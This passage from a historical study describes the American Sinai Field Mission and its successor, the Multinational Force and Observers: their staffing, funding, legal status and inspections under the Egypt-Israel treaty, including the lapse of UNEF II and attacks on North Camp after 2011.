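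### Intelligence specialists helped to build the system

Aldrich's distinction between establishing the system and operating it had large practical effects. Charles Stiles of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States, led the technical half of the survey team in December 1975. The team also included a Marine colonel and an Army sensor specialist. As a courtesy, the administration told the chairmen of the two foreign affairs committees in Congress who was on the team.

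The Defense Department was sometimes more cautious than the lawyers. In early 1976 Air Force technicians flew to Israel with borrowed communications equipment. They were eligible to enter the Sinai, but the department ordered them to stay in Tel Aviv, so they relayed instructions to the civilians setting up the equipment at the camp. The four Army specialists who laid the sensor fields did go to the passes.

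Congress was mainly concerned that Americans might be caught in a war, and the distinction dealt with that reasonably well. It did much less to prevent spying, because a rule about who operates a monitoring system does little to control what its builders put inside it. An NSA engineer who helped choose an antenna's site could, in principle, also have arranged for it to collect something else after he went home. Nothing in *Genesis* suggests that this happened, and the sensors were ordinary unclassified models.

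The planners tried to depend less on the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies once the mission was running. This was one reason they hired the MITRE Corporation for technical advice, which cost $500,000 a year more than using government staff.

### Officials and contractors

The planners turned to a private company largely because they had ruled out everyone else. Within the government, only the Defense Department and the CIA had the necessary skills, and neither could operate in the field. A company could also move faster, and Kissinger wanted as few officials in the Sinai as possible.

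Six firms bid for the contract. E-Systems was the only one that planned to use no major foreign subcontractors. The selection committee saw this as an advantage because it thought this would reduce the risk of complications.

By 1978 the 160 Americans at the mission were doing the following work:

| Group | Number | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Government employees | 22 | Management, liaison with Egypt and Israel, secure communications |
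| E-Systems operations staff | 34 | Watch stations and sensor fields |
| E-Systems support staff | 104 | Maintenance, catering, security and other services |

Nearly two-thirds of the staff therefore worked to keep the desert camp running. The government employees came mostly from the State Department, its aid agency and its information agency. They made the decisions that could cause a diplomatic quarrel. The duty officer signed violation reports, and liaison officers watched the gates of J-1 and E-1. Kontos told ADST that liaison was "a ticklish matter" and needed people with a feel for the politics.

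Many of the contractors came from around Greenville, Texas, where E-Systems had a plant, and had never worked abroad. Kontos, who ran the operation from Washington, gave them a short course on the Middle East and remembered very little trouble. James Bahti, who lived at the camp as deputy director in 1978 and 1979, remembered boredom, drinking and fights, and said the mission had sent some people home.

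Some contractors took sides, which was a more serious problem for a neutral monitor. White, the liaison officer, told ADST that several of the Texans openly disliked Israelis and preferred Egyptians. After he invited two Israeli officers to dinner at the camp, a group of drunken contractors confronted him with an anti-Jewish insult. Their supervisor threatened to fire them. White stressed that most of the Texans showed no such prejudice.

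Hiring only Americans did not guarantee that each of them would be impartial. The division of work gave some protection, because a contractor who disliked Israelis could not send a report to Cairo by himself. He could still influence one, since the operators were usually first to identify an intruder. None of the former staff members described a report distorted by bias.

### April 1977: both governments refuse other nationals

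Congress had asked for regular reports on replacing Americans, and it took a strong interest in the answer. In April 1977 Kontos asked senior Egyptian and Israeli officials whether people from other countries could fill some of the support jobs. He was not proposing that they run the sensors or deal with the two armies. According to *Genesis*, both governments firmly opposed the idea and gave similar reasons:

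- **The mission was working.** Both were fully satisfied with it and thought that its success "was due in no small part to its wholly American composition".
- **Newcomers would cause practical problems.** The officials expected administrative difficulties and possible security risks.
- **Their legal status would be complicated.** Each government concerned would have to negotiate new arrangements for them.
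- **It would set a precedent.** Changing the staff would in effect alter part of Sinai II, and either side might then ask for other changes.

The praise for Americans is the weakest evidence here. It came from Egyptian and Israeli officials speaking to the American in charge, whose government gave both countries a great deal of aid, so they were unlikely to tell him that his staff's nationality made no difference. The account also comes from a history that his own organisation commissioned.

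The fear of a precedent is a more convincing reason because it explains why the two governments objected even to foreign cooks and mechanics. Neither would have gained much from cheaper support staff, and either could have been harmed if the other began to reopen the agreement. The Americans had used a similar argument in the sensor-field dispute of December 1975.

Maestrone's account also independently supports the security concern. He worked on the Egyptian end of the 1975 negotiations as deputy head of the American embassy in Cairo. He told ADST that Israel had insisted from the start on excluding local employees because it feared that Egyptians working for the mission might be intelligence agents. People from other countries could also have been spies, but they would have had less reason to work for either army.

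The mission also considered hiring Bedouin from the buffer zone for unskilled work. Each would have needed a health certificate from the UN, and background checks and documents from both Egypt and Israel. The planners decided this was impractical.

The refusal shows that both governments preferred to keep the Americans they knew rather than make an unnecessary change. Since nobody had tried other monitors, we can't conclude that only Americans could have done the work. The preference also depended on the United States being outside the dispute, so it would not carry over to monitoring between Washington and Beijing, where the United States would be a party.

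After April 1977, only technology could realistically reduce the number of Americans, and not by much. A remote camera might replace an observer, but the camp still needed electricians and cooks. Both governments kept to their position, and the staff remained entirely American.

### Symmetry

If all the monitors came from one country, that country had to treat both sides alike. The mission called this principle "symmetry" and applied it to inspection and reporting procedures, as well as to where staff took leave and bought supplies.

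The mission even split its leaders' families between Egypt and Israel. Thorne, the director, had his family in Cairo, and his deputy, Roberts, had his in Jerusalem. The two men lived at the camp and, according to Kontos, may have seen their wives only every two weeks or so. The next director, Leamon Hunt, and his deputy, Bahti, kept the same arrangement. Kontos also alternated between Cairo and Jerusalem as the first stop on his visits.

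The staff also had to think about appearances in small matters. In April 1979 the mission hosted the ceremony at which Egypt and Israel exchanged the documents ratifying their peace treaty. Israel supplied flagpoles and crowd barriers painted Israeli blue. Bahti told ADST that he warned the American embassy in Cairo, and the ambassador agreed that the colour would cause trouble. The Israelis repainted everything silver.

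The mission found it harder to rely equally on Egypt and Israel for supplies, because Israel had better facilities near the camp. It drew its water from an Israeli pipeline and relied on an Israeli air base 40 km away for emergency hospital care. It had planned to land the heavy concrete rooms for the permanent camp at Port Said in Egypt, but the only crane there that could lift them was out of service, and war and heavy military traffic had wrecked some of the roads. The ships went to Ashdod in Israel instead, after a shipping company sought assurances that Arab countries would not blacklist it.

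*Genesis* reports that the mission bought most of its fresh food in Israel and most of its fuel in Egypt, but Kontos remembered the fruit and vegetables coming from Egypt. The sums were small, and Egypt had more reason to care about both sides receiving identical reports than about where the mission bought its food. The water supply, however, did leave the camp dependent on one of the armies it was watching.

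### The MFO: soldiers from many countries, American inspectors

The United States organised the MFO after the UN proved unavailable. The force's soldiers came from about a dozen countries in the early years, with infantry battalions from the United States, Fiji and Colombia. Egypt and Israel accepted these foreign battalions in 1982, although they had refused foreign cooks in 1977. A separate group of civilian observers, all American, checked troops and equipment against the treaty limits.

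The two decisions can be reconciled because a change in 1977 would have disturbed an arrangement that already worked, while in 1981 the two governments were negotiating a new one and could settle the nationality of every unit in advance. They also kept Americans in the job most like the old mission's. The MFO took over the State Department's existing observers, according to Robert Steven, who led the observer unit from 1984 to 1986 and again from 1987.

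Egypt and Israel set out the rules in a Protocol of 3 August 1981. They ask for contingents only from countries acceptable to both, so either can exclude a country. They also appoint the Director General, who chooses the force commander with their approval. In letters accompanying the Protocol, the United States and the two parties agreed that the Director General would be an American suggested by the United States. If Egypt and Israel cannot agree on a Director General or a commander, they accept the American proposal. The first Director General was Hunt, who had directed the Sinai Field Mission.

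In November 1981, before the force deployed, Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands offered to take part, but they linked their offer to a European declaration that favoured bringing the PLO into peace talks. Israel threatened to reject them because it objected to these political terms, not to the competence of their soldiers. It accepted all four early in 1982, after American mediation.

The need for specialist skills narrowed the choice further. Robert Duemling, who negotiated with contributing governments for the United States, told ADST that the force needed a signals company trained to NATO standards and able to work in English. Britain said it could not spare one. The head of the Dutch army also thought he could not provide one, because his conscripts would have to extend their service by three months. He advertised the posts anyway at Duemling's request, and 1,000 people volunteered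 for 60 places.

The observer unit accepted military veterans despite the earlier suspicion of military backgrounds. Steven remembered about 30 observers, half from the State Department and half American military veterans, many of them from the Army's special forces. Richard Stockman, an observer in 1984 and 1985, remembered 12 from each group. He and his State Department colleagues took a year's leave, with a right to return to their old jobs, so they worked for the MFO during their tour.

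Nationality and party approval did not ensure that the observers were qualified. Steven complained to ADST that many of the State Department recruits he found in 1984 were clerks and secretaries who had got the job through friends, and that some could not read a map. Washington and the MFO's headquarters in Rome chose them without consulting him. He could only assess each observer in writing at the end of a one-year contract and recommend whether to renew it.

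Senior staff also told Steven, indirectly, that the job was unsuitable for women. The Sinai Field Mission had employed some women in its later years, but only two of the observers he inherited were women. One objection was that women could not change the heavy tyres on the unit's vehicles, but Steven found that some of the men could not either. By the time he left for good, half of the State Department observers were women. He thought the best of them got more information than the men, because Egyptian officers at remote desert posts were happy to keep talking to them.

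## Why did a force outside the United Nations take over?

Egypt and Israel turned to a force outside the United Nations because the Soviet Union would not let the Security Council provide a UN force. Both governments had wanted UNEF II to stay, and their 1979 peace treaty assigned the monitoring to the UN. The MFO was their second choice, although its terms protected Israel better against a repeat of 1967 than the terms of either UN force had.

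### The treaty's plan for UN monitors

Under the treaty, Israel would leave the Sinai in stages over three years, and the two governments would ask the UN for "forces and observers" to supervise the new military limits. According to UN Peacekeeping, the UN personnel would have run checkpoints and patrols along the border, watched a strip on the Israeli side and kept the Strait of Tiran open to shipping. The parties expected UNEF II to do this work. In a document attached to the treaty, the United States promised to organise a multinational force of equal strength if the UN could not do it.

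The treaty also dealt with Israel's fear that a UN force would again leave at Egypt's request, as it had in 1967. If Egypt alone wanted the force to go, the Security Council would have to approve, with all five permanent members voting in favour. The United States could therefore have kept the force in place by withholding its vote. But this rule applied only to removing a force, and could not make the Council send one or renew its mandate when it ran out.

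### A mandate that lapsed without a vote

UNEF II's mandate ran for fixed terms, and the Security Council had renewed it eight times. In October 1978, a month after Egypt and Israel agreed the framework for peace at Camp David, the Soviet Union opposed renewing it for another full year. The Council settled on nine months, ending on 24 July 1979.

By then the treaty was in force, and many Arab states and the Palestine Liberation Organization opposed it too. Kuwait wrote that it could not accept any UN involvement in a treaty between only two countries, and later said that it spoke for the whole Arab group. The United Nations yearbook for 1979 also records that five days before the deadline, Secretary-General Kurt Waldheim reported that the sector had been quiet, with no serious incidents, and that Egypt and Israel both wanted the force to continue. Neither failure nor opposition from Egypt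 or Israel therefore explains why UNEF II ended.

UN records show no Soviet veto of the renewal, although some accounts report one. The United Nations' *Meetings conducted by the Security Council in 1979* lists no formal meeting on 24 July and two Soviet vetoes that year, on 15 January and 16 March, both concerning South-East Asia. JTA's *UN Unit Lets Unef Mandate Expire* (1979) reported that the Council made its decision in a closed, informal 45-minute meeting, after the Soviet Union had threatened to veto the renewal if it came to a vote. Waldheim then wrote to the Council's president that he understood there would be no extension and that the mandate would lapse at midnight.

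The Soviet threat had the same result as a veto but was easier to carry out. To veto a resolution, the Soviet Union would have had to vote publicly against a peacekeeping force that both parties wanted. Because the mandate was about to run out, the Soviet Union only had to prevent an agreement.

### Why Israel refused UN truce observers

The United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a substitute, the UN Truce Supervision Organization (UNTSO). The UN had set up this body of military observers after the 1948 war to watch the truce lines, and 120 of its members were already helping UNEF II. Egypt accepted the UNTSO observers.

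Israel rejected the UNTSO observers. Its mission to the UN said that UNTSO had no clear mandate and was not under the Security Council's authority, and that after what happened in 1967, Israel could not rely on UN observers who answered to the Secretary-General. On the last day of the mandate, Israel's ambassador, Yehuda Blum, also complained that the United States was failing to keep its Camp David commitment, according to JTA's *Moves at UN to Solve Issue of Peacekeeping Forces in Sinai*.

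Israel objected mainly that the Secretary-General could withdraw the truce observers on his own authority, as Thant had withdrawn UNEF I. It was not simply refusing to deal with the UN, since it had just accepted a UN force in the treaty. A few observers also could not have replaced 4,000 soldiers, but Israel's statement was mostly about who controlled the observers.

Arab governments objected to the same compromise for the opposite reason. In September, Qatar wrote on behalf of the Arab group that no UN body, including UNTSO, should do anything that might help carry out the treaty.

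The UN remained unavailable for the rest of the Israeli withdrawal. On 18 May 1981 the Security Council's president confirmed that its members could not agree on the force that the treaty called for. The United States then had to keep its promise to organise an alternative force.

Roberts, the Field Mission's former deputy director, thought that the UN should authorise peacekeeping but was unsuited to running it. He told ADST that some of UNEF II's units had every vehicle and radio they needed, while others had little more than sidearms, and that the units could not communicate with one another. These problems do not explain why Egypt and Israel set up a force outside the UN, though they may be a good argument for one. Both countries knew UNEF II's weaknesses after more than five years, and they still asked to keep it.

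### The Field Mission learns to count tanks

The Sinai Field Mission filled most of the gap between UNEF II and the MFO. At talks in September 1979, the United States agreed to check whether both armies kept to the treaty's limits on troops, weapons and fortifications during the withdrawal. The mission began this work on 1 February 1980.

The treaty divided the Sinai into three zones, with Egypt's main force in Zone A, nearest the canal, and progressively lighter forces in Zones B and C. Zone D was a narrow strip inside Israel. JTA reported that the State Department gave the mission responsibility for Zones A and B and for Israel's technical installations in an interim buffer zone. The mission's area was now about two-thirds of the peninsula, up from 620 square kilometres around the passes.

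An inspection began with two days of low-level flights. Observers in light aircraft photographed military positions with hand-held cameras, which presumably helped the inspectors decide where to look. Four teams then went out on the ground, each with two American civilians and a liaison officer from the inspected country. They counted soldiers, tanks and other limited equipment by hand. Zone A took two days, and Zones B and C took a day each.

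The count was harder to dispute because a liaison officer from the inspected army had been there when the Americans made it. But his presence also gave that army some notice of where the Americans were going. Roberts's old sensor system had reported movement as it happened, while an inspection showed only what was present that day, so a commander could in principle have moved extra tanks in afterwards.

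Other checks reduced this risk. There were ground inspections at least twice a month and American reconnaissance flights once a week, and either government could ask for an extra inspection. The mission promptly reported the results to both governments.

The Sinai Field Mission's inspectors recorded 29 violations, all minor, before the mission closed in April 1982. That is about one every four weeks, or roughly one for every two rounds of inspection. In its earlier role, the mission had reported one violation every 16 days, but the two rates are not comparable. The sensors it used then recorded jeeps crossing a line, while the inspectors looked for too many troops or the wrong weapons. By the time of the inspections, Egypt and Israel were also at peace, and Israel was leaving the Sinai on schedule.

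The new operation was cheap for the area it covered. The State Department expected it to need 142 Americans and $16 million. Even if the $16 million covered only one year, it was less than the sensor operation's average of about $24 million a year, which included the cost of building the camp.

The Field Mission could not continue as it was after Israel's final withdrawal, because the treaty called for armed units to man checkpoints, patrol the border zone and protect navigation through the Strait of Tiran. The mission's small group of American civilians could count tanks but could not do this work, and Congress had never intended them to do it.

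### A short agreement with a long appendix

American, Egyptian and Israeli negotiators finished their draft in late June 1981, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Pact for Sinai peace force completed by 3 nations* (1981). Egypt and Israel signed the Protocol in Washington on 3 August, with the United States as witness. Congress authorised American participation on 29 December, as *Letters Concerning the United States and the Multinational Force and Observers* (1982) records. American troops had never before joined a peacekeeping operation in the Middle East.

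The main text, which the MFO publishes, has only nine paragraphs. The negotiators kept it short by giving the MFO all the duties the treaty had assigned to the UN, so they did not have to renegotiate the military limits. An annex covers command, inspections and money, and an appendix sets out the MFO's legal position in its two host countries.

The annex allowed three infantry battalions totalling no more than 2,000 troops, plus an observer unit, a coastal patrol, aircraft and support units. They had to be in place by 20 March 1982 and start work at 1 p.m. on 25 April, the day of Israel's final withdrawal. If the MFO confirms a violation, the government responsible must correct it within 48 hours, though the Protocol sets no penalty for missing this deadline.

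### An organisation that can sign contracts

An organisation has legal personality if the law treats it as a body with its own rights and duties, separate from its members. The Protocol never uses the term for the MFO, but it gives the MFO most of the powers that usually come with legal personality. The Director General can hire staff, sign contracts, buy and sell property and go to court on the MFO's behalf.

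A dispute between the MFO and a host government over the MFO's legal privileges goes to three arbitrators if the two sides cannot settle it. The MFO's Director General names one, the government names another, and the two sides choose the third together. The MFO therefore has the same standing in the dispute as the state whose army it inspects.

Other governments soon treated the MFO as a body that could make international agreements. *Exchanges of Notes concerning the Establishment of a Multinational Force and Observers* (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1982) is an agreement between the United Kingdom and the MFO's Director General, which Britain published in its official treaty series. The Dutch Tractatenblad (1982) contains a similar letter, in which the Director General accepts about 105 people for a signals unit, a military police unit and the MFO's staff.

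The MFO needed this status because, unlike UNEF II, it had no parent organisation whose lawyers, treaties and credit it could rely on. Without this status, it would have had to ask Egypt or Israel to sign for its helicopters, which would have given that country leverage over the force that inspected the other.

The MFO cannot own land or buildings in Egypt or Israel without the government's consent. It now owns offices in Rome and Tel Aviv, but its two camps in the Sinai belong to Egypt, which lets it use them free of charge.

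### The Director General's powers

The Director General serves for four years, and Egypt and Israel can renew his term or replace him early. His military commander must be a general of a different nationality and serves for three years. Everyone in the MFO takes instructions only from the Director General and the chain of command below him. Soldiers remain members of their own armies, whose officers discipline them.

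The MFO's Director-General can raise any problem with either government, and if he or either government asks for a meeting, it must take place within 48 hours. He also recruits the national contingents and must obtain a promise from their governments not to withdraw them without "adequate prior notification", a term the Protocol does not define.

The MFO's Director General works for only two governments, and the Protocol gives him no power to end the mission. UN Secretary-General U Thant, by contrast, decided on his own to withdraw UNEF I, even though he answered to the whole UN membership.

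The parties' control over the MFO also solved a problem with freedom of movement that had hampered UNEF II. The Security Council wanted a geographical balance of contingents, including some from countries without diplomatic relations with Israel. Israel refused to let soldiers from Ghana, Indonesia, Poland and Senegal move through areas it controlled, and the UN had to station them elsewhere despite Waldheim's protests. The Protocol gives the MFO the freedom of movement it needs for its work. Israel no longer had a reason to restrict particular soldiers, because it could refuse their country's participation in advance.

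Leamon Hunt, the MFO's first Director General, came from the Sinai Field Mission, so Egypt and Israel had already been able to judge his neutrality for themselves. He was still in office when gunmen shot him dead on 15 February 1984 in Rome, where the MFO had its headquarters. The Red Brigades, an Italian left-wing terrorist group, claimed responsibility.

### Privileges that protect a report

Most of the appendix concerns everyday matters such as driving licences, duty-free beer and the price of electricity. A few of its rules bear directly on whether monitors can report honestly:

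- **Criminal law:** Only their own countries can try soldiers and civilian observers for crimes in Egypt or Israel. Other staff have immunity for what they say, write and do in their official work.
- **Premises:** Egyptian and Israeli officials can enter the MFO's camps and offices only with the Director General's consent.
- **Communications:** The MFO can run its own radio and telephone links, and neither government may censor its mail.
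- **Secrecy:** Staff may not disclose unpublished information that they learn in the job, even after they leave it, unless their duties require it or the Director General authorises it.

Without the first three rules, a host government that disliked a report could arrest the observer, search his office or cut off his radio. The fourth protects Egypt and Israel, since an observer counting tanks at an army base will also see other things there.

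The appendix also has a weak point, because the Director General must remove a member who has broken a host government's "laws, regulations, customs or traditions" if that government asks. Customs and traditions are vague enough for a government to use against an observer who has merely been inconvenient. However, the government could remove only individuals this way, and the Director General could replace them.

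### Three equal shares

Under the Protocol, Egypt and Israel divide any costs that other sources do not cover. In a separate letter, the United States agreed to pay an equal third, provided Congress approves the money each year.

*Origins*, the MFO's own history, explains that equal funding would give all three governments an active interest in the force's operations, and that paying for it would help Egypt and Israel identify with it. But Egypt and Israel also help pay for the inspection of their own armies and must approve the budget, so a government that could not dismiss the MFO might try to withhold money instead. The equal shares give some protection, since withholding money would be an open breach that the other two governments would notice immediately.

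All three paid in full in the year to 30 September 2025, according to the MFO's *Independent auditor's report*:

| Source of revenue | US$ million |
|---|---|
| Egypt | 24.0 |
| Israel | 24.0 |
| United States, regular contribution | 24.0 |
| United States, for protecting the force | 10.0 |
| Eight other governments, regular contributions | 1.9 |
| Japan, for a separate safety project | 0.5 |
| Investment and other income | 2.6 |
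| **Total** | **87.0** |

The shares are equal only in the regular budget, because the United States gave an extra $10 million, which brought its share to about 39% of all revenue. Spending was $86.0 million, including $68.8 million for the monitoring mission. The accounts understate the full cost because countries that send troops generally pay the soldiers' basic salaries and Egypt charges no rent for the camps.

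The MFO also had $27.3 million in a reserve fund, which the three governments had asked for in 2010 to cover future deficits. This was slightly more than one government's annual contribution, so if Congress or either party failed to pay for a year, the MFO could probably keep working while the three governments argued about it. A second missed year would be much harder to cover.

### Who can send the MFO away?

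The negotiators had to replace the treaty's rule on removal because the Security Council had no authority over the new force. They used the treaty's procedure for changing its security arrangements instead. Either government can ask for a review, but both must agree to any change. The Protocol has no expiry date, and it also lets the two governments replace the MFO "by mutual agreement".

| Monitor | Who could end its work | Expiry date |
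|---|---|---|
| UNEF I | The Secretary-General, at Egypt's request | None |
| UNEF II | The Security Council, where one permanent member could block renewal | Every 3 to 12 months |
| Sinai Field Mission at the passes | Egypt and Israel together, or the United States | None, while Sinai II lasted |
| MFO | Egypt and Israel together | None |

The MFO's terms correct the faults that ended both UN forces. An Egyptian general could still hand the commander a letter asking him to leave, as one did in May 1967, but the commander would have no authority to comply. Egypt would also be breaking a treaty with Israel, whereas in 1967 it had only withdrawn its consent to a UN force on its own territory. The Soviet Union could not have ended the mission by refusing to renew it, and Russia cannot do so today.

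The protection is only legal. Like UNEF I, two thousand lightly armed soldiers could not stop an Egyptian division, and their governments might well bring them home if one approached. But if Egypt ordered them to leave, Israel would still have a clear warning that Egypt was abandoning the treaty.

The Protocol gives less protection against the loss of a major contributor. In February 2020 the Pentagon's leaders raised the possibility of ending American military participation, according to The Washington Institute's *UAVs and the Abraham Accords*. The idea lapsed for the time being after Mark Esper, the defence secretary and its main supporter, lost his job that November. Egypt and Israel could not have used the Protocol to keep American soldiers in the Sinai, because it requires only that a contributing country give notice before leaving.

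## How does the Multinational Force and Observers check the treaty's limits?

The MFO sends American civilians around the Sinai and a strip of Israel at least twice a month to count soldiers, weapons and military buildings. Its infantry, who make up most of the force, watch only the zone next to the border. Since 2005 Egypt and Israel have agreed to exceptions to the limits, mostly to let Egypt guard its border with Gaza and fight insurgents. The observers therefore often have to check a deployment against a private agreement as well as the treaty.

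### The four zones

Annex I of the 1979 treaty sets separate limits for each of four zones. The main ones, in the MFO's *The Egyptian-Israeli Peace Treaty*, are these:

| Zone | Where it lies | Troops | Weapons and vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Western Sinai, from the Suez Canal to line A | One Egyptian mechanised infantry division of up to 22,000 people | Up to 230 tanks, 480 armoured personnel vehicles, 126 artillery pieces and 126 anti-aircraft guns, with some anti-aircraft missiles |
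| B | Central Sinai, between lines A and B | Four Egyptian border battalions, up to 4,000 people in total | Light weapons and wheeled vehicles |
| C | Eastern Sinai, from line B to the border | No Egyptian soldiers, only the monitoring force and Egyptian civil police | Light weapons for the police |
| D | A strip of Israel along the border | Four Israeli infantry battalions, up to 4,000 people in total | Up to 180 armoured personnel vehicles, but no tanks or artillery |

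Egypt may keep up to 26,000 soldiers in the Sinai, but most of them must stay in the west and none may enter the zone along the border. Israel returned the peninsula in exchange for keeping the desert between the two armies nearly empty of troops. Assaf Orion's *Steadfast Vision, Flexible Implementation* (Institute for National Security Studies, 2016) describes the demilitarised area as an alternative to keeping Israeli troops there.

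The treaty also restricts aircraft. Egyptian combat aircraft may fly only over Zone A and Israeli ones only over Zone D. Neither country may station armed aircraft in any zone, and any airfields they build there must be civilian.

Annex I bans everything that it does not specifically permit. The border battalions in Zone B may have only light weapons, so an observer who finds a howitzer there does not have to work out why it is there. Buildings are harder to judge because the treaty allows the Egyptian division in Zone A to have "military installations" and field fortifications without limiting their number or size.

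### Infantry, patrol boats and observers

Most MFO soldiers monitor Zone C and never inspect an army base. According to a 1999 MFO handbook, the force's three infantry battalions divided the zone into six sectors. In June 1998 the force had 30 remote sites there. Soldiers at the checkpoints monitored the paved roads into the zone, while those at the observation posts reported what they saw nearby. The battalions also patrolled on foot, in vehicles and by helicopter.

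An Italian unit with three patrol vessels, based at the port of Sharm el-Sheikh, monitored freedom of navigation in the Strait of Tiran. It did not count troops.

The Civilian Observer Unit had only 15 members in 1999, but no other part of the MFO regularly inspected all four zones. A Fijian soldier at a checkpoint might see tanks entering Zone C, but he could not know how many Egypt had near the canal. The observers could count those tanks, though only on the days they visited. They also did all the monitoring in Israel, because the treaty assigns Zone D to observers and keeps the MFO's infantry out of it.

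### What happens on an inspection

The unit carried out its 1,000th inspection from 11 to 15 February 2024, according to the MFO's *News & Media* page. The MFO calls these inspections "verification missions".

The unit's inspections start with reconnaissance flights, as the Sinai Field Mission's did. In August 2025 the MFO had eight Black Hawk helicopters and a small C-12 Huron aeroplane, which it used for the observers' flights and other tasks.

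The teams then go to the military sites, mostly in all-terrain vehicles and sometimes by helicopter. They check the number of soldiers, the weapons and the buildings against the limits for that zone. In 1999 a typical inspection took two to four days, and over a full cycle the observers covered every Egyptian and Israeli installation in the four zones.

An Egyptian army liaison officer accompanies the team in Zones A, B and C, and an Israeli officer in Zone D. Egypt and Israel also control the border crossings between Zones C and D. In 1999 the MFO's own Hungarian military police searched its vehicles at the crossings. A single observer caught smuggling would have given either government a reason to restrict the others' movements.

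If the observers find something that may break the treaty, the case goes up to Rome:

1. The force commander reports the possible violation to the Director General.
2. The Director General decides whether it is a violation.
3. The commander, after coordinating with the Director General, reports the violation to both Egypt and Israel.
4. The MFO discusses the matter with the government responsible until that government corrects it.

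The MFO's handbook says that most governments' corrections were immediate and that others followed "a period of dialogue". It does not say how many violations there were or how long the slower corrections took, so a reader can't tell whether the Protocol's 48-hour deadline for corrections had much effect in practice.

The process is slower than the Sinai Field Mission's, in which one duty officer could alert both capitals within five minutes. Speed mattered more at the passes, where a violation might have been the start of an attack. An extra battalion in Zone B is unlikely to need a response within minutes, and sending the case to Rome gives the MFO time to check the facts before it accuses anyone.

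### Inspections within 48 hours

Either government can also ask for an extra inspection, which the MFO must carry out within 48 hours. These inspections are most useful for detecting things that can't be moved. Egypt could withdraw a few tanks from Zone C before the observers arrived, but it could not remove a runway or fill in a large tunnel.

The total of 1,000 inspections suggests that extra ones have been rare. The MFO began work on 25 April 1982, and two inspections a month would have come to about 1,003 by mid-February 2024. However, the MFO may count requested inspections separately, or it may have missed some regular ones.

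A government that suspects a violation can raise it at a regular meeting instead of demanding an inspection, which is close to an open accusation. According to the MFO's *Our Mission* page, officers from the force commander's staff meet Egyptian and Israeli liaison officers every day. Senior officials from both countries also meet the MFO in Rome once a year. For example, an Israeli officer can ask about a new building in Zone B at a daily meeting, and the observers can look at it on their next regular visit.

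### Exceptions by consent

Egypt and Israel could formally change the treaty's limits, but they have generally preferred a less formal method called Agreed Activities, which leaves the written limits unchanged. Under this method, the two governments agree that the MFO will not treat a particular deployment as a violation, even though the treaty would otherwise forbid it.

When Egypt wants to send forces beyond the treaty's limits, it tells the MFO which ones, and the MFO passes the request to Israel (Gold, 2015, *Sinai Militancy and the Threat to International Forces*). If Israel approves, the MFO tracks the deployment and reports whether Egypt stays within the new limits. Egyptian and Israeli officers have had a direct line to each other since 2011, but requests for extra forces still had to go through the MFO when Gold was writing.

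This gives the MFO a record of exactly what Israel has approved. Without it, an Egyptian and an Israeli general could end a telephone call with different ideas of how many tanks they had agreed on.

The exceptions are supposed to be temporary and reversible. According to the INSS analysis, both governments agreed that the exceptions would not permanently change the treaty. This made it easier for Israel to approve them, since allowing 20 tanks for one operation did not give Egypt a right to keep them there. But an informal exception can last for years if neither government wants to bring up ending it.

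### Border guards at Rafah

Egypt and Israel made the first large exception by written agreement in 2005, as Israel prepared to withdraw from the Gaza Strip, which borders Zone C near the town of Rafah. The treaty allowed Egypt only lightly armed police in Zone C. Both governments wanted a stronger force at the border, so they agreed to replace a police battalion with a battalion of Egyptian border guards.

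The MFO began monitoring the border guards on 1 September 2005. It checks the number, type and location of their personnel, weapons, equipment and infrastructure against the agreement. The observers could therefore use much the same methods as before, with different limits.

Egypt and Israel amended the agreement on 11 July 2007, 30 April 2018 and 7 November 2021. The Israeli army presented the 2021 change as strengthening the Egyptian army's security presence around Rafah. The MFO's public account gives the dates of the amendments but not the new limits.

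Some outsiders also wanted the MFO to monitor smuggling through the tunnels under the Gaza border. Egypt, Israel and the MFO's leaders decided against it, and the INSS analysis calls this wise. Counting border guards requires the cooperation of an army that has agreed to the checks, but smugglers had made no such agreement. Observers looking for their tunnels would have been doing police work in a dangerous area.

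### Egyptian tanks return to the border

Much larger deployments followed the fall of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in early 2011. That summer Egypt sent tanks to Rafah for the first time since signing the treaty. Attacks by armed groups increased further after the army removed President Mohamed Morsi in July 2013. The most important group, Ansar Bayt al-Maqdis, pledged allegiance to the Islamic State in November 2014 and renamed itself Wilayat Sinai ("Sinai Province").

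Israel had good reason to approve the extra forces, because the same militants had attacked it. Gold wrote in 2015 that Israel trusted Egypt more than at any other time in their history. Some officials in Jerusalem had complained that Egypt was using the treaty's limits as an excuse not to secure the Sinai.

The Middle East Institute, a research organisation in Washington, asked how the MFO could do its job when both governments had agreed that exceeding the limits was essential to their security. A single deployment is fairly simple to check, since an observer can count tanks against an agreed figure of 40 as easily as against a treaty limit of zero. Checking gets harder when many exceptions overlap, because observers have to know which agreement covers each unit, when that agreement expires and whether the unit is in the right place.

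Counting Egypt's extra forces was also a practical problem, because Egypt sent them to fight in the north-east, the most dangerous part of the Sinai for the observers.

### The attacks on North Camp

The MFO's headquarters was in the middle of the fighting, at North Camp, near the village of al-Gorah and about 20 km from the Mediterranean coast. Local Bedouin had often protested outside MFO sites to get the Egyptian government's attention, and over time the MFO noticed that some protesters were heavily armed.

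Gold lists several serious incidents:

- **27 May 2011:** A roadside bomb badly damaged an MFO vehicle near the Gaza border.
- **14 September 2012:** A violent crowd broke into North Camp, destroyed a guard tower and injured eight people.
- **13 April 2013:** Armed men kidnapped a Hungarian member of the force from a bus stuck in traffic and held him briefly.
- **9 June 2015:** Wilayat Sinai fired mortars at the airport next to North Camp and called the MFO "crusader forces" protecting Israel.

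These dangers affected the inspections. For part of 2013, MFO units travelled in the north-east only with an Egyptian military escort. This was awkward because the observers were there to check on the Egyptian army. In August 2013, Fijian soldiers from the MFO took over the escorts.

The MFO also used aircraft more, except in the north-east. After militants shot down an Egyptian military helicopter there on 25 January 2014, the MFO stopped observation flights over the northern sector of Zone C. By then that sector contained the border guards at Rafah and many of the extra Egyptian troops. The observers could still go there by road, but without the flights that normally prepared them for a visit.

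The INSS analysis says, without giving details, that the MFO responded by expanding its methods of monitoring and improving its updates to the two governments. Gold's account of cancelled flights and escorted convoys suggests that monitoring instead became more limited, at least in the north-east. The updates may still have improved if Egypt and Israel were telling the MFO more themselves.

Militants could have attacked the MFO's isolated posts far more often than they did. Gold thinks they held back mainly because the force was important to the local economy. In 2012 the MFO paid about $1 million to Bedouin and other local staff and almost $2 million to local contractors, and it tried to employ people from every Bedouin tribe in the Sinai. Wilayat Sinai depended on the same communities and would have hurt its own supporters by driving the MFO out.

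### The move south in 2016

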